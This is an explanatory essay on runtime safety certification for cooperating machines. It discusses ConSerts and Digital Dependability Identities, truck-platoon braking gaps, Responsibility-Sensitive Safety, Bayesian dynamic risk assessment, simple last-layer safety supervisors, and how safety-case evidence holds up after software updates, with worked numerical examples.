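When two machines meet, their software first checks whether they can work together. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the opening of an online handbook on ConSerts, explains that a guarantee meets a demand only if both concern the same type of service and their values are compatible. If a robot demands a transmission delay of at most 5 milliseconds, a network that guarantees 3 is good enough, but one that guarantees 8 is not.

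After that, the evaluation starts with the systems that depend on no other system. They work out their guarantees from their own evidence and pass them on. The next systems use these guarantees to check their demands, and so on up to the system that leads the cooperation. The systems repeat the evaluation for as long as they work together. The handbook's software takes a majority vote over recent readings, so that one bad reading doesn't change the result. This delays the reaction slightly, because a real fault has to appear in two out of three readings before the software responds.

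The machines also need a common format. One such format is the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), a machine-readable assurance case that accompanies a system from design to the end of its life. It contains the usual claims and evidence, as well as the system's demands on other systems. A supplier can send it to a manufacturer, who merges it into the assurance case for the whole product.

In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) explain that a machine in operation carries only a reduced DDI, and they use ConSerts for this. The reduced DDI keeps the guarantees, the conditions and the logic between them, and leaves out the analyses. This makes it quick to evaluate, but a machine that receives a guarantee can't examine the evidence for it.

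### The tractor and the baler

A round baler picks up rows of cut hay or straw and rolls them into bales. In automated baling, the baler controls the tractor that pulls it. The baler sets the tractor's speed and steering to follow the row, stops the tractor when the bale is full, and ejects the bale. The driver then restarts the process. A scanner on the front of the tractor can measure the row ahead.

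The baler also leads the cooperation on safety. In the example, the manufacturers have agreed that the maker of the baling software is responsible for the whole combination while it is working. Schneider and colleagues consider such a leader necessary because an ordinary member has information only about its own part. The leadership ends when the cooperation does.

The baler's engineers therefore analyse the hazards of the combination, including that the tractor accelerates or steers when it shouldn't, or starts moving while somebody is standing beside it. They then sort the possible causes according to who can deal with them:

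| Possible cause | How the baler's engineers deal with it |
|---|---|
| The baling software requests too much speed | Conventional checks inside the baler |
| The tractor accelerates without a command | A demand on the tractor |
| The scanner misjudges the row | Error detection in the baler, a demand on the scanner, or both |
| People may be near the machines | Runtime evidence from satellite position and a map |

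The tractor's maker has to guarantee how rigorously its engineers have protected against unwanted acceleration. The agricultural safety standard grades this in levels, of which d is stricter than c. A tractor that starts by itself can kill, and a bystander can do nothing about it. If people are exposed to this danger for 1% to 10% of the operating time, as they might be close to houses, the engineers require level d. For 0.1% to 1%, level c is enough. In simplified form, this gives the baler three guarantees:

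| Guarantee | Condition | What the baler may do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The tractor guarantees level d | Use full automation everywhere |
| Medium | The tractor guarantees level c, and the machines are far from houses | Use full automation in such places only |
| Default | None | Neither steer nor start from standstill automatically |

The outcome can also set a speed limit. Suppose the machines must be able to stop within 10 metres and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. If the tractor guarantees to obey a stop command within half a second, the baler can allow 23 kilometres an hour. If the tractor needs two seconds, or gives no guarantee, the limit is 14 kilometres an hour.

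The medium guarantee depends on the map. If somebody has built a playground since the map was last updated, the machines may use full automation beside it with a tractor that meets only level c. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that such a positioning mechanism must itself be safe, and assume for the example that engineers can make it so.

### A truck platoon at 80 km/h

Trucks in a platoon save fuel by driving close together, where the air resistance is lower. The follower needs enough room to stop if the leader brakes hard, so good brakes on the leading truck are a danger to the truck behind. Adler and colleagues point out that a follower with no information has to assume the best possible brakes on the leader. If both trucks drive at speed *v*, the follower reacts after a delay *t*, and the trucks brake at *a*_f (follower) and *a*_l (leader), the gap has to be at least

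d = vt + (v²/2)(1/a_f − 1/a_l).

The first term is the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The second is the difference between the two braking distances. At 80 kilometres an hour, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a follower that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the gap depends on the leader as follows:

| What the follower's maker can rely on | Leader's hardest braking | Gap |
|---|---|---|
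| A general physical limit on braking | 9.8 m/s² | 30.9 m |
| A limit that holds for all trucks it may follow | 8 m/s² | 25.2 m |
| A guarantee from this particular leader | 6 m/s² | 14.9 m |

The leader's guarantee therefore saves more than ten metres compared with the limit for all trucks.

Reich and colleagues worked out ConSerts for a platoon of two trucks with a human driver in the leading one. They make the follower responsible for the gap between the trucks because only the follower can bring the platoon into a safe state if the radio link fails. The follower needs evidence that the communication delay stays below 300 milliseconds and that its own speed measurement is sound. It also needs the leader to send its speed, which the leader can measure much better than the follower can.

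This demand has two versions. The leader can guarantee that it overstates its speed by at most 2 kilometres an hour while both of its measurement methods work, one using wheel sensors and the other engine speed. If the wheel sensors fail, it can guarantee only 4 kilometres an hour. With the braking figures above and a leader that brakes at 6, the gap would have to be 16.9 metres when both methods work and 18.9 metres when the wheel sensors fail. The platoon could therefore continue after the failure by adding two metres to the gap, whereas a system with a single fixed contract would have to end the cooperation. Reich and colleagues derive these certificates step by step from a hazard analysis, but they report no test drives with trucks.

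Conditions can also change faster than the trucks can adapt. Adler and colleagues distinguish between a leader that reports its braking capability once, for an ideal road, and one that keeps updating it. Suppose it starts to rain, and the follower can now brake at only 3 metres per second squared and the leader at 4. The gap then has to be 27.2 metres instead of 14.9. If the follower slows by 5 kilometres an hour, it needs about nine seconds to open that gap, and until then it is too close. The trucks need to detect the rain early, slow down together or keep a larger gap than they need in dry conditions.

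### What if the guarantee is false?

Suppose the leader guarantees to brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared but then brakes at 8, perhaps because its maker tested it with a full load and today it is nearly empty. The follower is 14.9 metres behind but needs a gap of 25.2 metres to avoid a collision. It hits the leader 2.7 seconds after the braking began, at about 37 kilometres an hour, when the leader has almost stopped. If the follower had kept the gap used when the leader's braking power is unknown, it would have stopped just in time.

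Exchanging guarantees shifts the job of providing evidence from the follower's maker to the leader's maker. Instead of the follower's maker showing that no truck it might follow brakes harder than 8, the leader's maker has to show that its own truck never brakes harder than 6, whatever the load, tyres and road. By the rule for tests without a failure, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 emergency stops exceeds the limit would take 30,000 stops without a violation. Engineers can also support the claim with physics and brake design, though that takes work too. Reich and colleagues rate the danger of too small a gap at the strictest automotive safety level, and require a monitor that replaces a worst-case assumption to meet the same level.

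It also matters how the lead truck limits its braking. If its brakes cannot physically exceed 6 m/s², the guarantee does not lengthen its stopping distance. But if software holds back stronger brakes, the truck needs 41 metres to stop from 80 kilometres an hour instead of 31, not counting the driver's reaction time. The guarantee would then endanger a person standing 35 metres ahead. The follower's certificate covers only the gap between the trucks, so an analyst has to look for this hazard in the platoon as a whole.

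The follower has few ways to check the guarantee it receives. A digital signature can establish which company issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the brakes perform as guaranteed. The follower could compare the leader's braking with the guarantee over time, but drivers rarely brake hard enough to test it, and thousands of gentle stops would fit a limit of 6 as well as a limit of 8.

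### Demonstrators and what they tested

The ConSerts handbook gives the example of a robot arm that handles material from boxes on a workbench while a person brings and collects the boxes. A laser scanner monitors the floor, and its guarantee is the time left before anyone could reach the arm, assuming that people approach at 1.6 metres per second.

Suppose the scanner takes 0.095 seconds to react, and the allowances for measurement error and people's outstretched arms add up to 1.18 metres. Together, the reaction time and allowances take up 1.33 metres of the monitored zone. The robot arm then has 1.04 seconds to stop if the zone is 3 metres, and 0.42 seconds if it is 2 metres. If the robot needs 0.8 seconds to stop from full speed, it may run at full speed with the larger zone but has to use a slower mode with the smaller one. In practice, the workspace's certificate also subtracts the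 network delay, and a health and safety engineer has to approve the installation in person.

The analysts rated the risk of a collision with the arm at 4 on a risk index before the safety measures and 1 afterwards. Both ratings are judgements, and Fraunhofer IESE warns that the analysis is an example that may be incomplete or wrong. Nobody counted collisions or near misses with and without ConSerts, so the demonstrator provides no measurement of risk reduction.

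There is evidence that the software is practical. In *Live in ConSerts*, Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos (2021) generated monitoring programs automatically from ConSerts and demonstrated them on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. According to the handbook, such a program has about 150 lines of fixed code and ten more for each element of the certificate, so one with 40 elements would have about 550 lines. A person can review that much code in full, which is a great advantage over a neural network. *Multi-Partner Project* describes how researchers in SESAME, a later European project on teams of robots, used ConSerts to combine several kinds of monitor on search-and-rescue drones.

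Kabir and Papadopoulos, in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, object that such certificates work only if engineers can foresee every configuration, and that this is impossible for a typical system of systems. They propose giving each system a software agent that carries its DDI, monitors the system's condition and exchanges information with the other agents. The DDI may contain probabilistic models as well as ConSerts.

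Their example is a production cell in which three robots have to drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot can do all three jobs but only one at a time, and its tools can break. A Bayesian network combines the robots' reports and decides whether the cell can continue, has to reassign the jobs or must stop. Kabir and Papadopoulos report six invented cases:

| Cases | Situation | Result |
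|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every robot can do its assigned job | Continue |
| 2 | At least one robot can't do its job, but another assignment would work | Reassign |
| 2 | No assignment would work | Stop |

All six answers are right, but the example doesn't really test how the agents handle unforeseen situations. Each of the three robots has eight possible conditions, depending on which tools work, and there are six ways to share out three jobs. That makes 3,072 cases, which an ordinary program could quickly check in advance. "Safe" also means only that the cell can finish its product, and a failure to finish wouldn't injure anyone. The example shows that agents can combine reports about known kinds of fault, which ConSerts can also do.

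In a more ambitious part of the framework, agents check whether their own models still match reality. If a model is wrong, the people in charge can suspend the automatic certification, or the agent might repair the model by machine learning. Suspending certification is a sensible precaution. Repair is more doubtful, because the strength of a ConSert is that experts have checked every formula, which would not be true of one the agent had just learned.

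### Why there are still no products

Runtime composition means finding, connecting and coordinating systems while they operate. *Runtime Composition in Dynamic System of Systems* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 studies of it from 2019 to 2024. The review describes the integration of unforeseen systems as "largely unsolved" and notes that most implementations rely on adaptation strategies defined in advance. Frequent configuration changes make verification resource-intensive, and the field has no standard benchmarks, so methods are hard to compare. The review's search terms didn't include safety, so it is better evidence about composition in general than about certificates.

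By 2024, the Fraunhofer researchers had been working on ConSerts for more than ten years. That year, Schneider and colleagues called the lack of shared information formats and protocols a significant obstacle. In farm machinery, for example, industry guidelines define how a baler signals a tractor to change speed, but the baler's maker still doesn't know the safety properties of the tractor's response. For a ConSert to work, both makers have to define "unwanted acceleration" the same way, including its units and time limits, and a standards body would have to write such definitions for every type of service.

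Early adopters also gain little, because both machines in a pair need a ConSert. As with the cooperating cars in Ann Arbor, few pairs would qualify at first. If a tenth of tractors and a tenth of balers had a ConSert, only 1% of pairs would qualify.

Little appears to have changed by late 2026. Ashfaq and colleagues still list standard methods for integrating different systems among the open challenges. CORDIS, the European Union's information service on research projects, describes SESAME's benefits to industry as expected rather than achieved. A German application rule for autonomous systems gives DDIs some official recognition by referring to them, but no tractor, truck or robotaxi on sale seems to evaluate the ConSert of another company's machine.

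Railways are closer to having what is needed. *DEIS* (Armengaud, Macher and colleagues, 2017) describes the European Train Control System, in which different companies often supply the train and trackside equipment. A common specification lists the hazards for each side and sets a tolerable rate for them, so both sides already use the same definitions. The project planned to use DDIs to exchange safety information during development, which is easier than exchanging it between trains while they are running. Road traffic has no comparable specification for the guarantees that a robotaxi should give to a bus.

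### Hazards that nobody foresaw, and cooperation without a leader

A ConSert can work with a partner system that its engineers have never seen, as long as they foresaw the kinds of guarantee that matter. Armengaud and colleagues call these cases "known unknowns". Like an ordinary contract, a ConSert would not have helped the rental cars on the ferries unless someone had anticipated that cars might travel by ship.

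In 2017, Armengaud and colleagues suggested that machines could run prepared tests during operation and later change those tests. To handle hazards outside the engineers' requirements, machines would also have to redo the hazard analysis and set new safety goals, which the paper called "hardly conceivable" at the time. AI has improved greatly since then, but a hazard analysis that a machine has just written would still lack the expert review on which a ConSert depends.

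Finding a system to lead is a problem even when the hazards are well known. The baler and the following truck can lead because their cooperation has a clear purpose, few members and a definite beginning. Kabir and Papadopoulos argue that connected traffic has no leader, since no vehicle or traffic signal has authority over all the others. Schneider and colleagues answer that traffic can form many small, temporary hierarchies, one for each platoon or overtaking manoeuvre. That is plausible for manoeuvres that somebody starts deliberately. But the robotaxis and fire engines in San Francisco never agreed to cooperate, so none of them was leading when they met.

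Temporary hierarchies can also overlap. For example, a truck's platoon leader may request a gap of 15 metres while a merging car requests one of 40 metres. Somebody has to decide in advance which request takes priority, and the requests may come from vehicles made by different manufacturers.

Evaluation from the lowest system upward also requires that the dependencies contain no loops. Two robotaxis at a narrow junction can create a loop if each guarantees to keep clear only if the other does. Neither guarantee can be evaluated before the other, so neither robotaxi gives one, and both wait. Engineers can resolve circular contracts like those of the Norwegian ferry at design time, but the makers of the two robotaxis would need to have adopted the same rule beforehand, such as giving priority to the vehicle on the right.

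## Can a system judge risk for itself and act on the judgement?

A following truck's software can use a guarantee about the leading truck's brakes to calculate the gap it needs if the leader brakes, but not to estimate how likely the leader is to brake in the next few seconds. Human drivers judge this likelihood all the time, and drop back when they see somebody waiting at a crossing ahead. Several research groups want machines to make the same kind of judgement.

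### Dynamic risk management

Schneider and colleagues call their approach dynamic risk management. In a driverless bus, the software would repeat four steps for as long as the bus operates:

1. Monitor the street, using the bus's own sensors and data from other systems, and check the state of the brakes, cameras and computers.
2. Assess how likely each possible behaviour is to cause harm in the current situation, and how bad the harm would be.
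3. Assess what the bus and its partners can currently guarantee, for example with ConSerts.
4. Choose the behaviour that performs best among those that are safe enough.

The second and third steps belong together because the same fault is more dangerous in some situations than in others. A bus with a failing side camera can continue along an empty straight road, but it shouldn't turn across a cycle lane. If the bus couldn't assess its situation, its engineers would have to make it stop in both cases.

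The aim is to improve performance while assuring safety, not to reduce risk as such, so a bus that carries out the loop perfectly may be faster but exactly as dangerous as before. An evaluation that reports only journey times or only accidents is therefore incomplete.

In the proposed design, the loop runs alongside the ordinary driving software and adjusts its safety settings, such as the following distance. Both rely on the same perception software. If that software misses a pedestrian, neither the driving decision nor the risk assessment takes the pedestrian into account, which makes perception a common cause of failure.

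### Fixed rules for a safe distance

The simplest measure of risk on the road is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. For a bus at 14 metres per second that is 30 metres behind a car at 8 metres per second, the time to collision is five seconds. But if the bus follows two metres behind a car at the same speed, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite, even though light braking by the car would cause a crash.

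Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driving technology company Mobileye, avoids this mistake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the legal duty to take reasonable care and turn it into five rules, including "right-of-way is given, not taken". The rule against hitting somebody from behind requires a gap of at least

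d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the front vehicle brakes at its maximum, b_f, while the rear vehicle accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only its guaranteed minimum, b_r. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. This is the platoon formula with the rear vehicle's acceleration during the response time added.

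When the gap becomes too short, the rear vehicle has to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it will then never hit the vehicle in front, as long as that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. The software can check each neighbour separately and apply the strictest limit, so it doesn't have to examine every group of vehicles. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the lengthwise part of RSS, and carries the proof over to executable code.

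The proof is only as reliable as the numbers put into the formula. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculate the gap needed between two cars travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g (0.6 times the acceleration of gravity) and the front car at 1 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. Across all the braking conditions they consider, it ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, with the longest gap needed when a rear car on ice follows a car that stops almost instantly. A company that wanted its cars to be safe in every condition would have to make them keep that gap even on a dry summer day.

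Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the formula does not account for. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the front car has the better brakes, as the original proof assumes. If the rear car brakes at 1 g and the front car at only 0.3 g, the formula allows a gap of zero, although the cars would collide while both were still moving. The corrected minimum gap is 1.4 metres.

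RSS also doesn't account for likelihood. It requires the same gap on an empty motorway as behind a car approaching a crossing full of schoolchildren. Schneider and colleagues note that people often break the RSS distances in ordinary driving, so a vehicle that always keeps them may be overly cautious, which doesn't necessarily make it safer.

### SINADRA and a worked example

Reich and Trapp proposed situation-aware dynamic risk assessment (SINADRA), which uses Bayesian networks to imitate how people reason about risk. The network includes causes that come before a change in movement, such as a pedestrian who may make the car ahead brake. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) describes software that identifies the type of situation, predicts what others intend to do, generates the paths they might take and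 calculates the risk. The paper demonstrates this in a driving simulator for the risk that the vehicle in front brakes.

This small example uses invented numbers. A bus follows a car towards a crossing where, at this time of day, somebody wants to cross in 10% of cases. The car brakes hard 30% of the time when somebody wants to cross and 1% of the time when nobody does. The bus's camera software detects 90% of the people who want to cross and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where nobody does.

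Suppose the software reports a pedestrian. A correct report has a probability of 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%, and a false one 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Correct reports are twice as common, so the probability that somebody really wants to cross is two thirds. The probability that the car brakes hard is then

(2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 1%) ≈ 20%.

If the software reports no pedestrian, the same calculation gives 1.3%. Suppose one hard stop in 200 leads to a collision at the current gap. The chance of a collision on this approach is then about one in 1,000 with a reported pedestrian and one in 15,000 without. The bus can therefore drop back when a pedestrian is reported and stay close otherwise. Time to collision would not change until the car braked, and RSS would require the same gap in both cases.

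In exchange, the bus loses the RSS guarantee, because it now sometimes drives too close to the car ahead to stop safely. The network also includes only the causes its designers put in. Any other reason for the car ahead to brake, such as its passenger spotting a friend, is covered only by the general 1%. Every probability has to come from data or expert judgement, which may be wrong for a different street or year.

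### Evidence from simulations and drones

The most informative recent test is in *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which combines RSS with a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about pictures. The model is trained to classify the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from a car's front camera, and does so every two seconds. A fixed table converts its answers into values for grip and visibility, which set the limits in an RSS-based calculation. A conventional controller then drives within those limits, updating its commands 20 times a second.

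In the hardest test, a simulated car followed another that braked hard to a stop. There were 18 scenarios, and each controller drove each one three times. A run succeeded if the car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance:

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets the safety limits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Limits fixed for good conditions | 100% | 94% | 50% | 82% |
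| AI adjusts the driving but not the limits | 100% | 78% | 50% | 76% |
| No such limits | 100% | 50% | 6% | 52% |

On snow, the car with fixed limits usually kept enough distance, but it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane. In a separate test, the car with AI-set limits followed another car moving at constant speed, and kept an average gap of 24 metres on a clear day and 48 metres on an unlit night.

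This shows that adapting to the weather works better than assuming good weather. But the comparison leaves out a controller with limits fixed for snow, which a cautious engineer would choose. That controller might also have completed every run, though it would have driven needlessly slowly on dry roads. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the intended benefit of dynamic risk management, which is better performance than worst-case assumptions allow, without losing safety. Fifty-four runs without a failure also rule out only failure rates above about 5%, and repeats of the same scenario add little evidence.

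The fixed limits in the table are also the ones the car would use if the AI kept reporting a dry road and a clear view on snow, and half of the runs with those limits failed. The model misclassified the road surface in 0.57% of the test pictures. With one picture every two seconds, that would be about ten errors an hour, although many would be brief or harmless. The test pictures came from the same simulator as the training pictures and showed only dry, wet and snowy roads, so nobody tested the model on ice.

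*Multi-Partner Project* describes a real trial with three search-and-rescue drones that used SINADRA to decide whether to search an area again. If the person detector is uncertain, SINADRA estimates how serious it would be to have missed somebody, and the drone then searches again at once or moves on. In the reported example, uncertainty was above 90% at the original height, so the drone descended. Uncertainty fell to about 75%, and the detector's accuracy reached 99.8%.

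The paper doesn't give the accuracy at the original height, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The two final figures are also hard to reconcile. If 75% were the probability of an error, the detector would be wrong in three cases out of four. The 75% figure may still be useful as a warning level, but it isn't suitable as a probability in a risk calculation.

Another part of the trial shows how performance can improve while risk rises. One drone's battery overheated, and its charge dropped from 80% to 40%. Without the new software, the drone returned to base for a replacement. With it, the drone kept searching until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, by which time it had finished the search. Availability was 91% with the software and 80% without it. The added risk may be acceptable when the drone is searching a remote hillside for someone dying of cold, but it would be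 unacceptable over a crowd.

### A simple layer behind the AI

Engineers can limit the harm from a bad judgement by putting a simpler safety supervisor behind the AI. The AI-based risk estimator proposes a following distance, and a small, conventionally verified program brakes if the bus comes closer than a fixed rule allows. Schneider and colleagues make this last layer responsible for safety, though they want the outer layers to work so well that it hardly ever acts.

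The AI's quality still matters. If the AI creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the last layer fails in one of every 10,000 such situations, the bus has an accident about once in 10 million hours. If a change in the weather makes the AI create such a situation every hour, the accident rate rises to about one in 10,000 hours, even though the last layer works as well as before. Engineers can ignore the AI's quality only if the last layer is good enough to act all the time.

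Like any guard, the last layer needs a safe state to fall back on. A weeding robot can stop in the middle of a field, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) points out that aviation has relied on automation handing control to a pilot when something goes wrong. With fewer pilots on board, the automation will have to handle more of these problems itself.

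A sudden stop by the lead truck in a platoon protects whoever is in front of it but endangers the trucks behind, which rely on the leader's braking guarantee. The leader's supervisor therefore has to respect that guarantee even in an emergency, or the trucks have to drive further apart. Koopman and colleagues describe a leader braking on a cleared strip of road while the follower's tyres are on ice slightly to one side. The gap between cars at 90 kilometres an hour has to grow from 40.5 to 100 metres, by their figures, if the rear car can brake at only 0.3 g instead of 0.6 g.

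False stops also become more frequent in a platoon. Suppose each truck's supervisor brakes without reason once in 1,000 hours. In a platoon of ten, this happens to some truck about once in 100 hours, and the last truck has to stop every time, so it stops ten times as often as it would alone.

As a fallback, the rescue drones could continue, hold position, return to base or make an emergency landing. Holding position is safe only while the battery lasts. When one drone drops out, the software shares its remaining work among the drones that can still fly. If three drones divide an area equally and one leaves at the start, each of the other two must search half the area instead of a third. If hot weather caused the first battery to fail, the longer flights make a second failure more likely, which would leave the last drone to search everything.

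### Assuring the risk estimator

The risk estimator is itself an AI-based component, or at least depends on one for its inputs. Bayesian networks are easier to inspect than neural networks because people can read the causes and probabilities in them. *LADRI* (2024) loses this advantage because it uses machine learning to predict the risk itself. With either approach, somebody has to show that the estimates are good enough to act on.

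Fog at the crossing can make the estimate wrong. Suppose the camera software now detects only 50% of the people who want to cross, but the network still uses the clear-weather figure of 90%. When the software reports nobody, the network calculates a 1.3% probability of hard braking, but the true probability is 2.6%. If the bus drops back only when the calculated probability exceeds 2%, it stays close when it shouldn't. No rule in the network is wrong, and nothing alerts the bus to the error. Uncertainty wrappers and SafeML could help by warning the network that conditions have changed, but they also make errors.

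Ordinary AI is also far less reliable than required. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a safety function at the strictest level of the general industrial standard may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Common classification models err ten to ten thousand times as often, once in 10 to 1,000 cases. Yang and colleagues' road-surface classifier has an error rate of 0.57%, which is within the range for common models.

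Errors in risk estimates matter more when a system uses the estimates to choose what to do. Suppose the bus compares ten equally dangerous manoeuvres, and the estimator is as likely to rate each one too low as too high, independently of the others. The chance that it rates at least one too low is 99.9%, and the bus will choose the one it rates lowest. An estimator that is right on average can therefore be too optimistic about the manoeuvres the bus actually carries out.

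A natural test of risk estimates is to compare them with accidents. *ReSonAte* (2021) did this in a driving simulator and found a strong correlation between the estimated likelihood of a collision and the collisions that occurred. But the correlation would be just as strong if every estimate were ten times too low. Engineers can check a rating of one in 100 with a few thousand situations, but to support a rating of one in a million they need about 3 million similar situations without an accident. The lowest ratings, which allow the bus to drive closest, are therefore the hardest to check.

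Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using two independent sensing systems to deal with perception errors. If each makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, both do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They conclude that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough for validation. This works only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful because conditions such as fog could impair both systems at once. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) instead includes shared causes in the risk calculation before comparing the remaining risk with a tolerated limit. This is more realistic, but it requires knowing what the shared causes are.

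The other answer is to make safety depend only on the simple last layer. Nobody then has to trust the estimator, but the buses have to keep the extra distance it was meant to remove. Because the last layer cannot rely on the estimator's judgement that the road is dry, it has to enforce the worst-case gap of 35 metres every day, instead of allowing 17 metres on a dry road. A lane of 12-metre buses at 50 kilometres an hour would then carry about 1,070 buses an hour instead of 1,740.

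If the last layer enforces only 17 metres, the estimator has to add the rest when it rains, so safety in the rain depends on AI again. Any value in between gives up some performance to rely less on the estimator. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating conditions into many small regions and proving a safe distance for each. This narrows the problem to whether the vehicle is in the region its software has selected, which remains uncertain.

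The best solution is to give the last layer a few inputs that engineers can assure by conventional means. One example is a partner's ConSert for its brakes, and another could be a measurement of grip from braking gently from time to time, although the result applies only to the road already covered. There is no such simple measurement of a pedestrian's intentions, so that part of the performance gain will continue to depend on AI.

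### Risks that no single vehicle's estimate covers

All the methods for vehicles described here estimate the risk of collision. Any of them would have estimated almost no risk for a robotaxi stalled at a dark junction in San Francisco, because no sensor on the car could detect an ambulance several streets away.

Adding ambulances to the network would only partly help. Suppose each of 800 stationary cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of delaying an ambulance, and each company accepts that risk for a single car. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one ambulance is delayed is 55%. No car's software has calculated this combined risk, even though every car has stayed within its limit. Somebody would have to estimate the risk for each fleet, and for all fleets together, using data from several owners.

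Proofs about pairs of vehicles don't fill this gap. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies RSS to air taxis and notes that the rule assures the vehicles' safety, but that its effect on traffic flow "is not guaranteed". If every vehicle doubles its following distance when it starts to rain, each one is safer, but the road may jam. An estimator that predicts the behaviour of other vehicles from records of human drivers can also become inaccurate as more of those vehicles drive themselves. Two robotaxis may both enter a narrow junction because each predicts, from old data, that the other will give way.

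### How much risk is acceptable?

Even a perfect estimator would give only a probability and a severity, so the bus would still need a risk limit above which it slows down. Koopman and colleagues discuss a street lined with parked cars. A child could run out from behind any of them, but if drivers treated this as certain, traffic would come to a standstill. Anyone who drives past parked cars at a normal speed accepts some risk to a child.

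Suppose a driverless bus with 50 passengers slows from 14 to 8 metres per second along 200 metres of parked cars. Each passenger loses about 11 seconds. If the slower speed prevents one collision with a child in 10 million trips, the passengers lose about 170 years in total for each collision prevented. Engineers can improve both estimates, but whether the reduced risk justifies the delay is an ethical decision that no measurement can settle. It is a hard one because the passengers benefit from the higher speed while the child bears the danger.

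Fixed rules contain such decisions too. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS draws a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and that where this line falls depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise want regulation to set the assumptions about braking and response times. That is better than letting each company choose in private, because an assertive robotaxi can exploit a cautious bus. If the bus gives way whenever the estimated risk exceeds one in a million, and the robotaxi only when it exceeds one in 10,000, the robotaxi will nearly always go first, and the bus passengers will be delayed because the robotaxi's owner tolerates more risk.

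## Who answers for the whole, and what happens to the evidence when a part changes?

Suppose that on a Tuesday night a robotaxi company sends new camera software to its cars. The new version finds more pedestrians because it compares several pictures before it reports anybody, but its reports now reach other vehicles 0.4 seconds later. The bus company relies on these reports for children hidden behind parked vans. Nobody has touched a bus, yet on Wednesday morning part of the bus company's safety case is out of date:

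| Part of the bus company's case | After the update |
|---|---|
| No bus moves with a door open | Still supported |
| Buses stop for pedestrians whom their own cameras detect | Still supported |
| Robotaxi reports arrive within 0.3 seconds | False |
| Buses stop in time for a child whom a robotaxi reports | Unsupported, because the bus travels 5.6 metres further before it brakes |
| 300 robotaxi reports checked without an error | Evidence about the old software |
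| Simulated meetings with robotaxis at junctions | Evidence about the old software |

The robotaxi company's engineers know what they changed, but not that a bus company depends on the timing. The bus company's engineers, who know about this dependence, don't know that the timing has changed. If they find out, they can make the buses ignore the reports and drive slowly past parked vans. But they can't order the robotaxi company to restore the old version, and they can't end the cooperation altogether because the vehicles still share the streets. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo likewise decided for itself when to suspend its service.

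Forbidding updates would not solve the problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of not updating, which may be greater if the old version has a critical flaw. In this example, the new software may save more pedestrians in front of robotaxis than it endangers in front of buses, but nobody has the data to compare the two.

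### Which evidence survives an update?

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) describes how developers traditionally go through the safety case by hand after a change. They check whether each piece of evidence still supports its claim and whether the argument covers any new requirements. Software can help with this. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that marks each element of a case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". The algorithm needs models of the old and new systems, a record of their differences, and a map linking parts of the system to parts of the case.

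A single manufacturer can have all of these, but in the example the robotaxi company has the models and the record of changes, and the bus company has the case that needs checking. Even with everything in one place, the algorithm can follow only the links that somebody wrote down. If the robotaxis and the buses use a map from the same supplier and neither company has recorded this, the algorithm will mark elements "reuse" that need rechecking when the map changes. Following every recorded link can also turn a small change into a long list of things to recheck, because nearly everything in a case supports the top claim.

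Nobody has a general way to tell which parts engineers can safely leave alone. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that safety cases have no standard structure, which makes common tools hard to build. Some researchers treat a safety case as a model that a computer can evaluate, while others treat it as a document that explains a system to people.

The same question applies to evidence from operating experience. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, engineers often either keep all the old evidence after a change or discard all of it. Their conservative method gives it partial weight. In their change-of-season example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised confidence in the car's summer safety from 84% to 90%. But they kept the car's software the same throughout and left updates to future work.

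Frequent updates limit how much a company can learn about any one version. A fleet of 2,000 robotaxis that each drive 150 miles a day covers 9 million miles in a month. At the rates Waymo reports, the fleet would have about six injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 34 for human drivers. If an update doubled the fleet's rate, it would have about 12. With no change in the rate, chance would produce 12 or more in about one month out of fifty, so a month is enough to notice a large increase in injury crashes. But even human drivers would most likely have no fatal crash over 9 million miles, so a month of driving provides almost no evidence about deaths.

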